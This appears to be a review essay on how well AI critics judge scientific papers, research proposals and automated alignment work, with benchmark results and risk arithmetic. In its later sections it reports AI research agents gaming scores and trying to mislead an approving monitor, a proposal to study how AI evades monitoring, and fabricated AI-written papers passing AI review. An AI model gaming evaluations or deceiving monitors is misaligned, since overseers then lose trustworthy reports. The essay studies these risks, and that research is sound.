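The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their true criticisms were more often important. The second column probably makes the AI reviewers look better than they are, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, which gave the AI reviewers good reason to leave out trivial ones. Human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms. The best human reviewers produced about twice as many fully sound criticisms as GPT-5.2.

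The accuracy findings conflict with King and Worthington's, possibly because of the newer Claude model, the different fields or the choice of human reviewers. The stricter test probably matters as well, because experts can reject a criticism that is consistent with the manuscript but misunderstands the research.

Even expert ratings are an imperfect standard. When two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 86% of the time and about its significance only 60% of the time, so small differences between reviewers mean little.

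One common kind of bad criticism was calling something missing when the paper contained it, which the experts pointed out in 37 comments. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, complained that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper devoted seven lines and an equation to that correction. Kim and colleagues blame the way the reviewing agents summarized earlier material when their context window filled up, which lost details the agents later needed.

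The other kind, found in 54 comments, was a demand that ignored the customs of the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. An expert explained that the collaboration keeps such material inside CERN and doesn't expect authors to release it. Checking the criticism against the manuscript would not have revealed this problem, because the detail was indeed missing.

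### Whether critics find the flaws that matter

Human reviewers miss most of the errors inserted into papers to test them, so an AI critic can match them without finding many. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers with nine major and five minor inserted errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. Training made little difference, and the average for the third paper was 3.0. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine learning conference caught an inserted flaw. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) found that a language model could match typical human detection rates on short papers.

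In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the *BMJ* test with 15 language models. The models might have memorized the old papers, so the team added randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, marked the reviews against a fixed answer key, according to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026). The 15 models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for people, according to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It scored even higher on the newer trials, at 99%, so memory of the old papers can't explain its success.

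Other tests used a wider range of flaws. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 leading journals and had four models review them. Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, then compared their full system with a single request for a review. Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which uses human reviewers' criticisms as the reference flaws if two experts endorsed them.

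| Test | Recall | Evidence on false critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in medical trials (Geekweek Interia) | 53–96%, depending on the model | No rate reported |
| One flaw in a journal article (Hamroun) | 17.0–60.5%, depending on the model | 75.6% of reviews of the unaltered articles asked for major revision or rejection |
| Flaws in AI conference papers (Biswas and colleagues) | 43% with one request, 64% with the full system | No rate in this test |
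| Experts' endorsed criticisms (Kim and colleagues) | 14–39%, with at most five comments | 53–94% of comments correct, significant and well evidenced, according to an AI judge |

The medical result is impressive, but recall alone is not enough because it does not count false critiques. A critic that accused every trial of the same 14 standard errors would find 100% of the errors in these manuscripts, and would also make 14 false critiques of a sound one. Nothing suggests that Opus 5.5 did this, but ruling it out would require reviews of the same trials without the errors.

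The medical scores may also be so much higher than Hamroun's because the medical papers' flaws were of standard types. A reviewer can check a trial against a mental list of common problems, such as those with randomization, blinding and the choice of outcome. Hamroun's flaws were specific to each paper's field, so a checklist helps less. The studies also tested different models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the type of flaw.

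Hamroun interprets the many harsh recommendations as a sign of low specificity, meaning the models reject too much good work. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because published articles can have real weaknesses and a recommendation doesn't show whether the criticisms behind it are false. The disagreement between models is more informative. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the 200 articles, and another did so for all of them.

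Earlier models erred in the opposite direction, by accepting too many papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. AAAI's decision to leave scores and recommendations out of its AI reviews therefore looks sensible.

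The AAAI system found 76% of planted errors of correctness, its best result, and 45% of flaws in a paper's significance, its worst. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of those flaws, so the system dropped some when it combined its findings into one review. Respondents to the conference survey noticed the same weakness, complaining most often in written comments that the system judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

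PeerReview Bench measures agreement with people, so its recall figures understate what AI reviewers contribute. About a quarter of the AI criticisms in Kim and colleagues' main study matched nothing a human reviewer had raised, and experts judged 82% of these to be correct. Human reviewers also overlap little with each other. One person's review covered 26% of another's criticisms, about the same as the 27% that one AI review covered.

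The benchmark's precision figures warrant more caution. Experts had judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well evidenced, but the benchmark's AI judge rated 89% that way. The share was 53% with the experts and 75% with the AI judge for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50% and only 53% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark covers nearly the same papers as the experts reviewed, so the AI judge is probably more lenient than they were, and more so with some models than others.

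Adding more AI reviewers brings less variety than adding people. Pairs of criticisms by two AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs by two people. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things in a paper that human reviewers had criticized, but they made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. An editor who replaced a whole human panel with AI would lose many of the points that people raise, while replacing one person in three would reduce variety only a little.

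Papers with natural errors make a more realistic test than papers with planted errors. Zhang and Abernethy found that, among the reasoning models available in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 did best on their set of withdrawn arXiv papers. But the withdrawal notes are incomplete, so a critic's complaint may be correct even if the notes don't mention it. *Beyond Imitation* avoids some of this uncertainty by inserting logical contradictions that anyone can confirm from the text, though these may be easier to find than the mistakes scientists make.

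### Flaws that the text does not reveal

All these planted-flaw tests put the error in the manuscript, where a careful reader could in principle see it. Many serious errors leave no trace there. The following examples need progressively more than the text:

| Flaw | What a critic needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Twenty people give whole-number ratings, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48 | The text: 20 × 3.48 is 69.6, and whole numbers can't add up to that |
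| The methods section describes one formula, and the analysis uses another | The code |
| Two columns of the data have each other's labels | The data, and a record of how the team collected them |
| The published code does not produce the published results | The code, the data and a rerun |
| The instrument was faulty throughout the experiment | Calibration records or a new experiment |

A critic with only the paper's text can sometimes suspect the later flaws, for instance when an effect is implausibly large. It can't confirm them, so asking for the missing evidence is more useful than making an accusation.

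AI reviewers have an advantage when they can open a paper's code, because human reviewers seldom take the time to do so. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study praised AI reviewers for checking code in 28 comments. When reviewing a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the released code, and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the researchers had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The expert who rated the criticism admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

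An AI reviewer of a chemistry paper ran part of the paper's method. It suspected that a calculation would fail when two of the method's stored examples became nearly identical, tried such a case, and got an error. An author can reproduce that error in minutes. The test showed that the code could fail, but not that it had failed in any of the published runs.

Most of the evidence on AI reviewing doesn't cover checking a paper's code or supplementary files. King and Worthington gave Claude the manuscript without the supplementary files, which their human reviewers could consult. The AAAI system could run small pieces of Python to test a paper's mathematics, but it received only the paper's PDF. Of the 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study, 74% came with source code, so journals could already ask a critic to read and run the code for many submissions. For the rest, a critic couldn't check the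 computations, however well it read the manuscript.

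## Judging research proposals that have no answer key

A research proposal gives a critic less to check than a finished paper, because it has no results, data or code. The practical question is usually which of two experiments to run, and the only certain way to find out which is better is to run both.

Carrying out research proposals to see which ones succeed is rarely affordable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on 50 AI safety proposals based on real ones that each needed one or two researchers for four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month. Carrying out all 50 at that scale would take 200 project-months and up to $3 million of computing. Even then, a good idea could fail through poor execution or bad luck.

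### Substitutes for the right answer

Researchers who want to test a critic on proposals therefore have to choose something to stand in for the truth:

| Substitute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Experts' preferences | Experts disagree, and those who trained together may share the same blind spots |
| Past reviewers' scores | The reviewers read the finished paper, including results that a proposal doesn't have |
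| Measured results | They exist only for experiments that are cheap to run and easy to score |
| Later publications or citations | They reward popular topics and reveal nothing about directions that nobody tried |

Experts' opinions can also change once the work is done. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, describes research in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. *TastyBench* (2025) used citations instead, asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather them. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggested that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

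### How TASTE was built

Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences and put most of their effort into making those preferences reliable:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals written by people and worked out what questions might have prompted them. After filtering, and with some questions of their own, the researchers had 45 prompts.
2. The same model wrote three new proposals for each prompt, 135 in all.
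3. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each prompt, and each reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
4. The four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
5. A pair of proposals entered the benchmark only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

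This left 92 pairs. The test is whether a model prefers the proposal that the researcher preferred.

The filters were necessary because first opinions were almost no use as labels. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement across all confidence levels was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Among strong-confidence preferences, however, agreement rose from 59% before the discussion to 68% afterwards, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

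Transcripts of the discussions suggest why. Some disagreements came from mistakes that a conversation can fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But careful readers can still disagree after an hour of discussion if they have different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize (23% of cases), or if they weigh importance, novelty and tractability differently (21%).

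To estimate how well a person would do on the benchmark, Baig and colleagues compared its labels with scores from researchers outside the original discussion. Often no outsider had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each from the two outsiders who had rated that prompt. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both, it matched 83% of the time.

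### What a score of 60% means

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. A model that guessed would average 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

Fable 5 scored about 1.9 standard errors above chance, at the edge of the range in which 95% of guessers would fall. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time.

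The pairs also share proposals, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. A model that badly misjudges one proposal can get every pair containing it wrong, and ten wrong pairs lower its score by 11 percentage points.

There is better evidence that Fable 5 has some ability. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, it scored 69%, more than three standard errors above chance.

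The two scores together imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, much worse than guessing. In those pairs, both proposals answered the same prompt. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. The models got the same instructions, but their explanations still relied on the prompt in 42% of these cases, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. So part of what looks like a lack of judgment is a habit of rewarding proposals for answering the prompt, which a developer might fix more easily than a real lack of judgment. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

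Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which is within the range expected from guessing. Even a score clearly below chance wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had learned the opposite of good judgment. A model that guessed on the 74 mixed pairs and got 4 of the other 18 right would average 45%.

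The evidence for a gap between the best model and people is stronger than the evidence for a gap between that model and chance. The gap with people is 17 points, or roughly two and a half standard errors if the errors are independent. But the researchers' 77% covers clear-cut cases, chosen because somebody felt sure after a discussion. The researchers also had only about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it, so careful experts might score higher.

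### Approving weak plans

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a proposed experiment could test its hypothesis at all, which is an easier question than which proposal is better. They began with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. They kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed and dropped those with middling scores. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. The final set has 641 strong proposals and 458 weak ones.

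Twelve models judged the proposals, first with ordinary instructions and then with strict instructions to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

| | Weak proposals approved | Strong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary request | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict request | 19.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary request | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict request | 0% | 0% |
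| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary request | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict request | 27.8% | 66.4% |

With the ordinary request, a model's approval is weak evidence that a proposal is strong. If half of all proposals were weak, only 55% of those the average model approved would be strong. The strict request raises this to 65%, but the model then rejects almost two-thirds of the strong proposals. The best wording also depends on the model, since the strict request made Opus 4.6 more useful but GPT-5.4 useless.

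Reviewers may have marked a paper down for disappointing results that the models never saw, so Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound and 65.3% of those with low reviewer scores in the same sample. With such similar rates, hindsight is unlikely to explain the result. Only one expert read each proposal, so the study can't show how well a second person would have done. The models are also at least a generation behind the current ones.

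### Why finding errors is not enough

The same models can catch obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that plainly didn't match the hypothesis into 100 strong proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A critic can find this kind of mismatch by comparing two passages in the text, and once it has found the contradiction, nothing else in the proposal can outweigh it.

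Choosing between two plausible plans is a different task. One proposal in TASTE is to test whether an AI system running inside monitoring software can pick up clues, such as delays, that help it evade the monitor. A critic can check whether the plan includes a comparison with systems that lack those clues, but not whether the clues make much difference, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. Much of the proposal's value depends on that answer. An experienced researcher has a rough idea of it from similar projects, including some that failed and were never published.

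A list of flaws also isn't enough to rank proposals. Every proposal has weaknesses, and a critic that finds four in one and three in another still has to decide whether an important question with a weak method is better than a low-risk experiment that few people need. AI reviewers of finished papers have a similar limitation, as they find correctness errors more often than problems with a paper's significance.

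### When experiments supply the answer

Models look much better when the correct answer is a measured result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine learning problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts became the standard.

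The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert uses 40 GPU-hours to reach a result and the model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence that models can now plan a series of experiments, at least in conditions that suit them. Somebody else had chosen the problem, and a validation score showed after each experiment whether the last idea had worked. In real research, people often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, but a drop is what one would expect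 if quick feedback had been helping the models.

The models' methods also differed from the experts'. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submitted solutions. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' solutions.

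Kanke's study comes closer to the choice that TASTE poses and still uses real results. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, and ranked them. Kanke had other agents attempt all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three AI auditors judged the outcomes.

The experiment that the models ranked first was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. This doesn't show that the models judged the experiments well, because the experiment they wrote down first was the favourite about as often. The ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write down the obvious follow-up first and then rank it first. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, both alone and in teams.

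The models' forecasts were better than their rankings. Each model gave a probability that an experiment would pass a threshold set in advance, and the average squared error of these forecasts was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual pass rate. But a fresh copy of the model that had read only the paper and the five proposals did about as well, so the original model's extra reading made no measurable difference.

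Kanke had no human baseline, and the auditors were language models that favoured obvious follow-ups, as the proposers did. The auditors also had access to the outcomes and ranked experiments that had passed higher, usually because the evidence was clearer. A ranking that favours safe experiments would therefore score well even if a bolder choice would have taught researchers more.

### Whether the tests reward conformity

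TASTE counts any disagreement with its experts as an error, even though the critic may have noticed something they missed. This is a limitation because ten researchers from two AI safety programmes can't represent every reasonable view, and research sometimes advances when somebody pursues an idea that most colleagues dismissed.

It can't easily explain scores near 50%, though. Suppose the labels pick the truly better proposal with probability *e*, and the model does so with probability *m*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

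*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *m*)

With *e* = 80% and *m* = 90%, the model judges better than the experts and still agrees with them 74% of the time. Under these assumptions, agreement falls to 50% only if either the experts or the model are right just half the time. Conformity could hide the difference between a good model and a brilliant one, but it wouldn't make a brilliant model look as if it were guessing. The argument fails if the experts' mistakes are systematic, so that a better judge repeatedly disagrees with them on the same kinds of proposal.

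Agreement with experts is also useful in itself. Baig and colleagues point out that a model that predicts experienced researchers' judgments could replace some of the feedback they now give one another. That would speed up ordinary work, though it wouldn't help find ideas those researchers undervalue.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged model-written proposals by how closely they resembled papers that people later published. This standard is even more open to the criticism that it rewards conformity, and the researchers went on to test that criticism. Models could search the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with papers people published in the same areas in 2026, using the resemblance among those papers as a baseline. The proposals reached about 26% of the baseline in the literature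 they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often addressed the same problems as people did but seldom proposed the same concrete approach.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals that resemble no published paper might be overlooked opportunities. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that resembled no paper did worst. Overall, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success.

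This makes it unlikely that the models' unusual ideas are mostly good ones that have been overlooked. It doesn't rule that out, because the reviewers were also experts judging before any results existed, and they could share the habits of the researchers who wrote the papers. Measured outcomes avoid this problem, but so far they cover only short experiments with fast feedback. For a four-month safety project, expert opinion remains the main standard available, and by that standard models are not yet reliable enough to choose the project.

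## Whether AI review can keep up with persuasive AI authors

AI developers already use models for much of their research, and some plan to give them a growing share of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no AI tries to deceive anyone.

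### How honest research could mislead

In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the assessment is favorable enough, developers deploy the model, and it joins the research on its successor.

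Nobody can safely measure what a powerful model would do if it had the chance to cause serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise *fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear test of success and that human judgment on it is unreliable. An agent trained on people's flawed judgments will tend to make mistakes that those people don't notice.

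An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. Starting from even odds and treating the results as independent, a reader would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rest on the same assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and the results mean nothing. The chance of scheming is then

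0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

or about fifty times higher. A critic that reviewed the papers one at a time would find no flaw in any of them.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. But a mistaken safety assessment might be discovered only after developers had deployed a dangerous model.

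### What a critic changes

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI agents' mistakes are likely to be harder for reviewers to catch than human researchers' mistakes. A critic helps with some of these problems more than others.

Training a model on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. A critic reduces this problem if it finds errors that reviewers miss, because training then stops rewarding those errors. But once the critic's verdicts feed into training, the surviving errors will be those that both the critic and the reviewers miss, and overoptimization can begin again.

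AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI critics are most likely to help with errors like this, because they can check every file in a project, and anyone can see and fix the problem once a critic has pointed it out.

A future safety argument might depend on concepts that no person understands. A critic can still help if it reduces the dispute to something a person can check, such as a counterexample. Otherwise the evaluator has to decide which model to believe. Splitting the argument into smaller questions may not remove the difficulty, because some of those questions will be fuzzy too, such as how well results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger one.

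The fourth reason is that AI agents' outputs are correlated, and a critic is likely to share this weakness. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they may all accept the same false assumption. Choosing a critic from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

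*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, then 13.0% of false claims get past both models. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 11.1%, while halving one model's error rate and keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 8.3%.

Those two values of ρ are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. These results suggest choosing an outside critic mainly for its accuracy. However, the models judged fixed claims, and their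 errors may be more correlated when one judges what another has written. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also confirmed that models' errors tend to overlap more as the models become more capable.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors that two models share, even without an answer key. If both models accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and also "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they share an error whichever statement is true. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted in their written answers were false, and contradictions alone could establish that at least 11% were. The check would miss the error if both models consistently got the comparison backwards.

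Bowkis and colleagues' fifth reason is that AI agents may produce more research than people can review carefully. One reader of the paper replied that people will compensate by trusting AI-written research less. Each result would then change their minds only slightly, so the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. That is plausible, but people can discount the work by the right amount only if they know roughly how many flaws remain after review. Another reader, who tests AI systems that act in the physical world, pointed out that researchers can measure which situations their tests have covered. They would then rely less on overall judgment, although good coverage doesn't show that a test measures the right thing.

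### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had been more hopeful in January 2026, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a separate model judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Simple additions to the training data had large effects.

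Leike thinks researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to take over, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Because the model would work at a human level in their own field, they could still read and understand what it did. This would postpone the problem of arguments that nobody can follow, but it would help less with errors that look right to readers.

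Leike also admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. He suggests compensating for models' weak judgment by having them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times. Models' scores on TASTE suggest they need such help. Replication would expose lucky results, but copies of one model may repeat the same mistake. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports case studies in which independent reruns of AI research agents converged on the same strategies and failures.

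A reader made a related objection to Leike. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and a field run by one model or a few similar ones would lose that protection. Fuzzy judgments also occur throughout a project, in decisions such as what to plot and which pattern to mention, so nobody can isolate them and check only those.

Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and adjust their instructions to the models. He also thought that most of the small judgments matter little. That may be true of most projects, but a safety assessment could fail because of one important judgment that nobody questioned.

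In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. He thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the best evidence for optimism about empirical work. In this study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and checked its scores.

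Benchmarks made this work checkable, because a method's success didn't depend on how persuasively an agent described it. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and none on the other would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 40%. The agents never saw the test questions and had no access to one additional benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

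For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures those ideas covered. But the comparison favoured the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

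Some agents cheated. Before each training run, one monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or imitated a stronger model, and another checked that the code matched the agent's written description. Afterwards, a third monitor searched the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread every record it flagged. These checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them all.

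In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was the method that Chen and colleagues reported for a failure.

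The 2.4% is a minimum because it covers only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the checks may have shared the agents' blind spots even if the model didn't favour its own work. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The hidden benchmark is better protection, because an agent that doesn't know the questions exist can't easily raise the score without changing the model's behaviour.

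Success on small models may not carry over to the models people use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which nine copies of Claude far outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem. But the winning method had no effect when Anthropic tried it on its production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and then the results vanished in production*.

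In a more encouraging trial from the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence than a score on a hidden benchmark would be.

### When AI agents write and review the papers

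If no benchmark exists, an AI reviewer may have to judge AI research by reading it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated this for machine learning papers. They took 100 human-written submissions to the ICLR conference and had a research agent, built from two DeepSeek models, write a paper on the same topic as each. A review agent then acted out the whole process, with three reviewers, a reply from the author and a final assessment. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. The latest version of the study uses review models from 2026:

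| Review model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

To save money, the research agent in this simulation predicted its results instead of running experiments. AI reviewers accepted more than half of the resulting fabricated papers.

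Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the review agent had favoured the AI paper most and showed each pair to two computer scientists, without saying who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the AI paper in 10, with 3 ties. Because these were the most extreme pairs, the result shows that the review agent can be badly wrong, but not how often.

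Style probably contributed to the scores. When a model reworded 40% of each human-written paper without changing the reported results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Self-preference can't fully explain the scores, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini come from different developers than the models that wrote the papers.

The review models also scored papers about risks, biases and other limitations of AI 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that human reviewers had rated equally highly. A reviewer with this tendency would undervalue some of the evidence that a safety assessment needs most.

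### Measuring whether review keeps up

Neither the August study nor the simulation shows whether review is gaining on AI authors or falling behind. One way to find out is to count the flaws that remain after review. If a piece of work has *F* flaws and review finds a share *R* of them, the number of undetected flaws is

*U* = *F*(1 − *R*)

Review keeps up if *U* does not rise from one generation of models to the next. An illustrative case shows how it could rise even while authors improve:

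| | Older author model | Newer author model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws per paper | 10 | 4 |
| Recall of the review | 80% | 40% |
| Flaws found | 8 | 1.6 |
| Undetected flaws | 2 | 2.4 |

The newer model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but more of them get past review. The evaluator sees only that the number of reported mistakes has fallen from 8 to 1.6, and could easily conclude that the work has become five times as reliable. Review would need to find at least half of the newer model's mistakes to keep the number of undetected ones at 2.

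If the newer model also writes ten times as many papers, the total number of undetected flaws becomes 12 times as high. The count should give more weight to serious flaws, because one fatal error can matter more than several small ones.

The same critic tends to catch a smaller share of errors as authors improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the author was stronger. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma models, the accuracy gap between the smaller and larger model shrank by 75.7%, presumably because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors.

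*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern on harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. All these models are now old, and neither study followed authors and critics as both improved. The studies show how *U* could rise, but not whether it has.

### A test with hidden flaws

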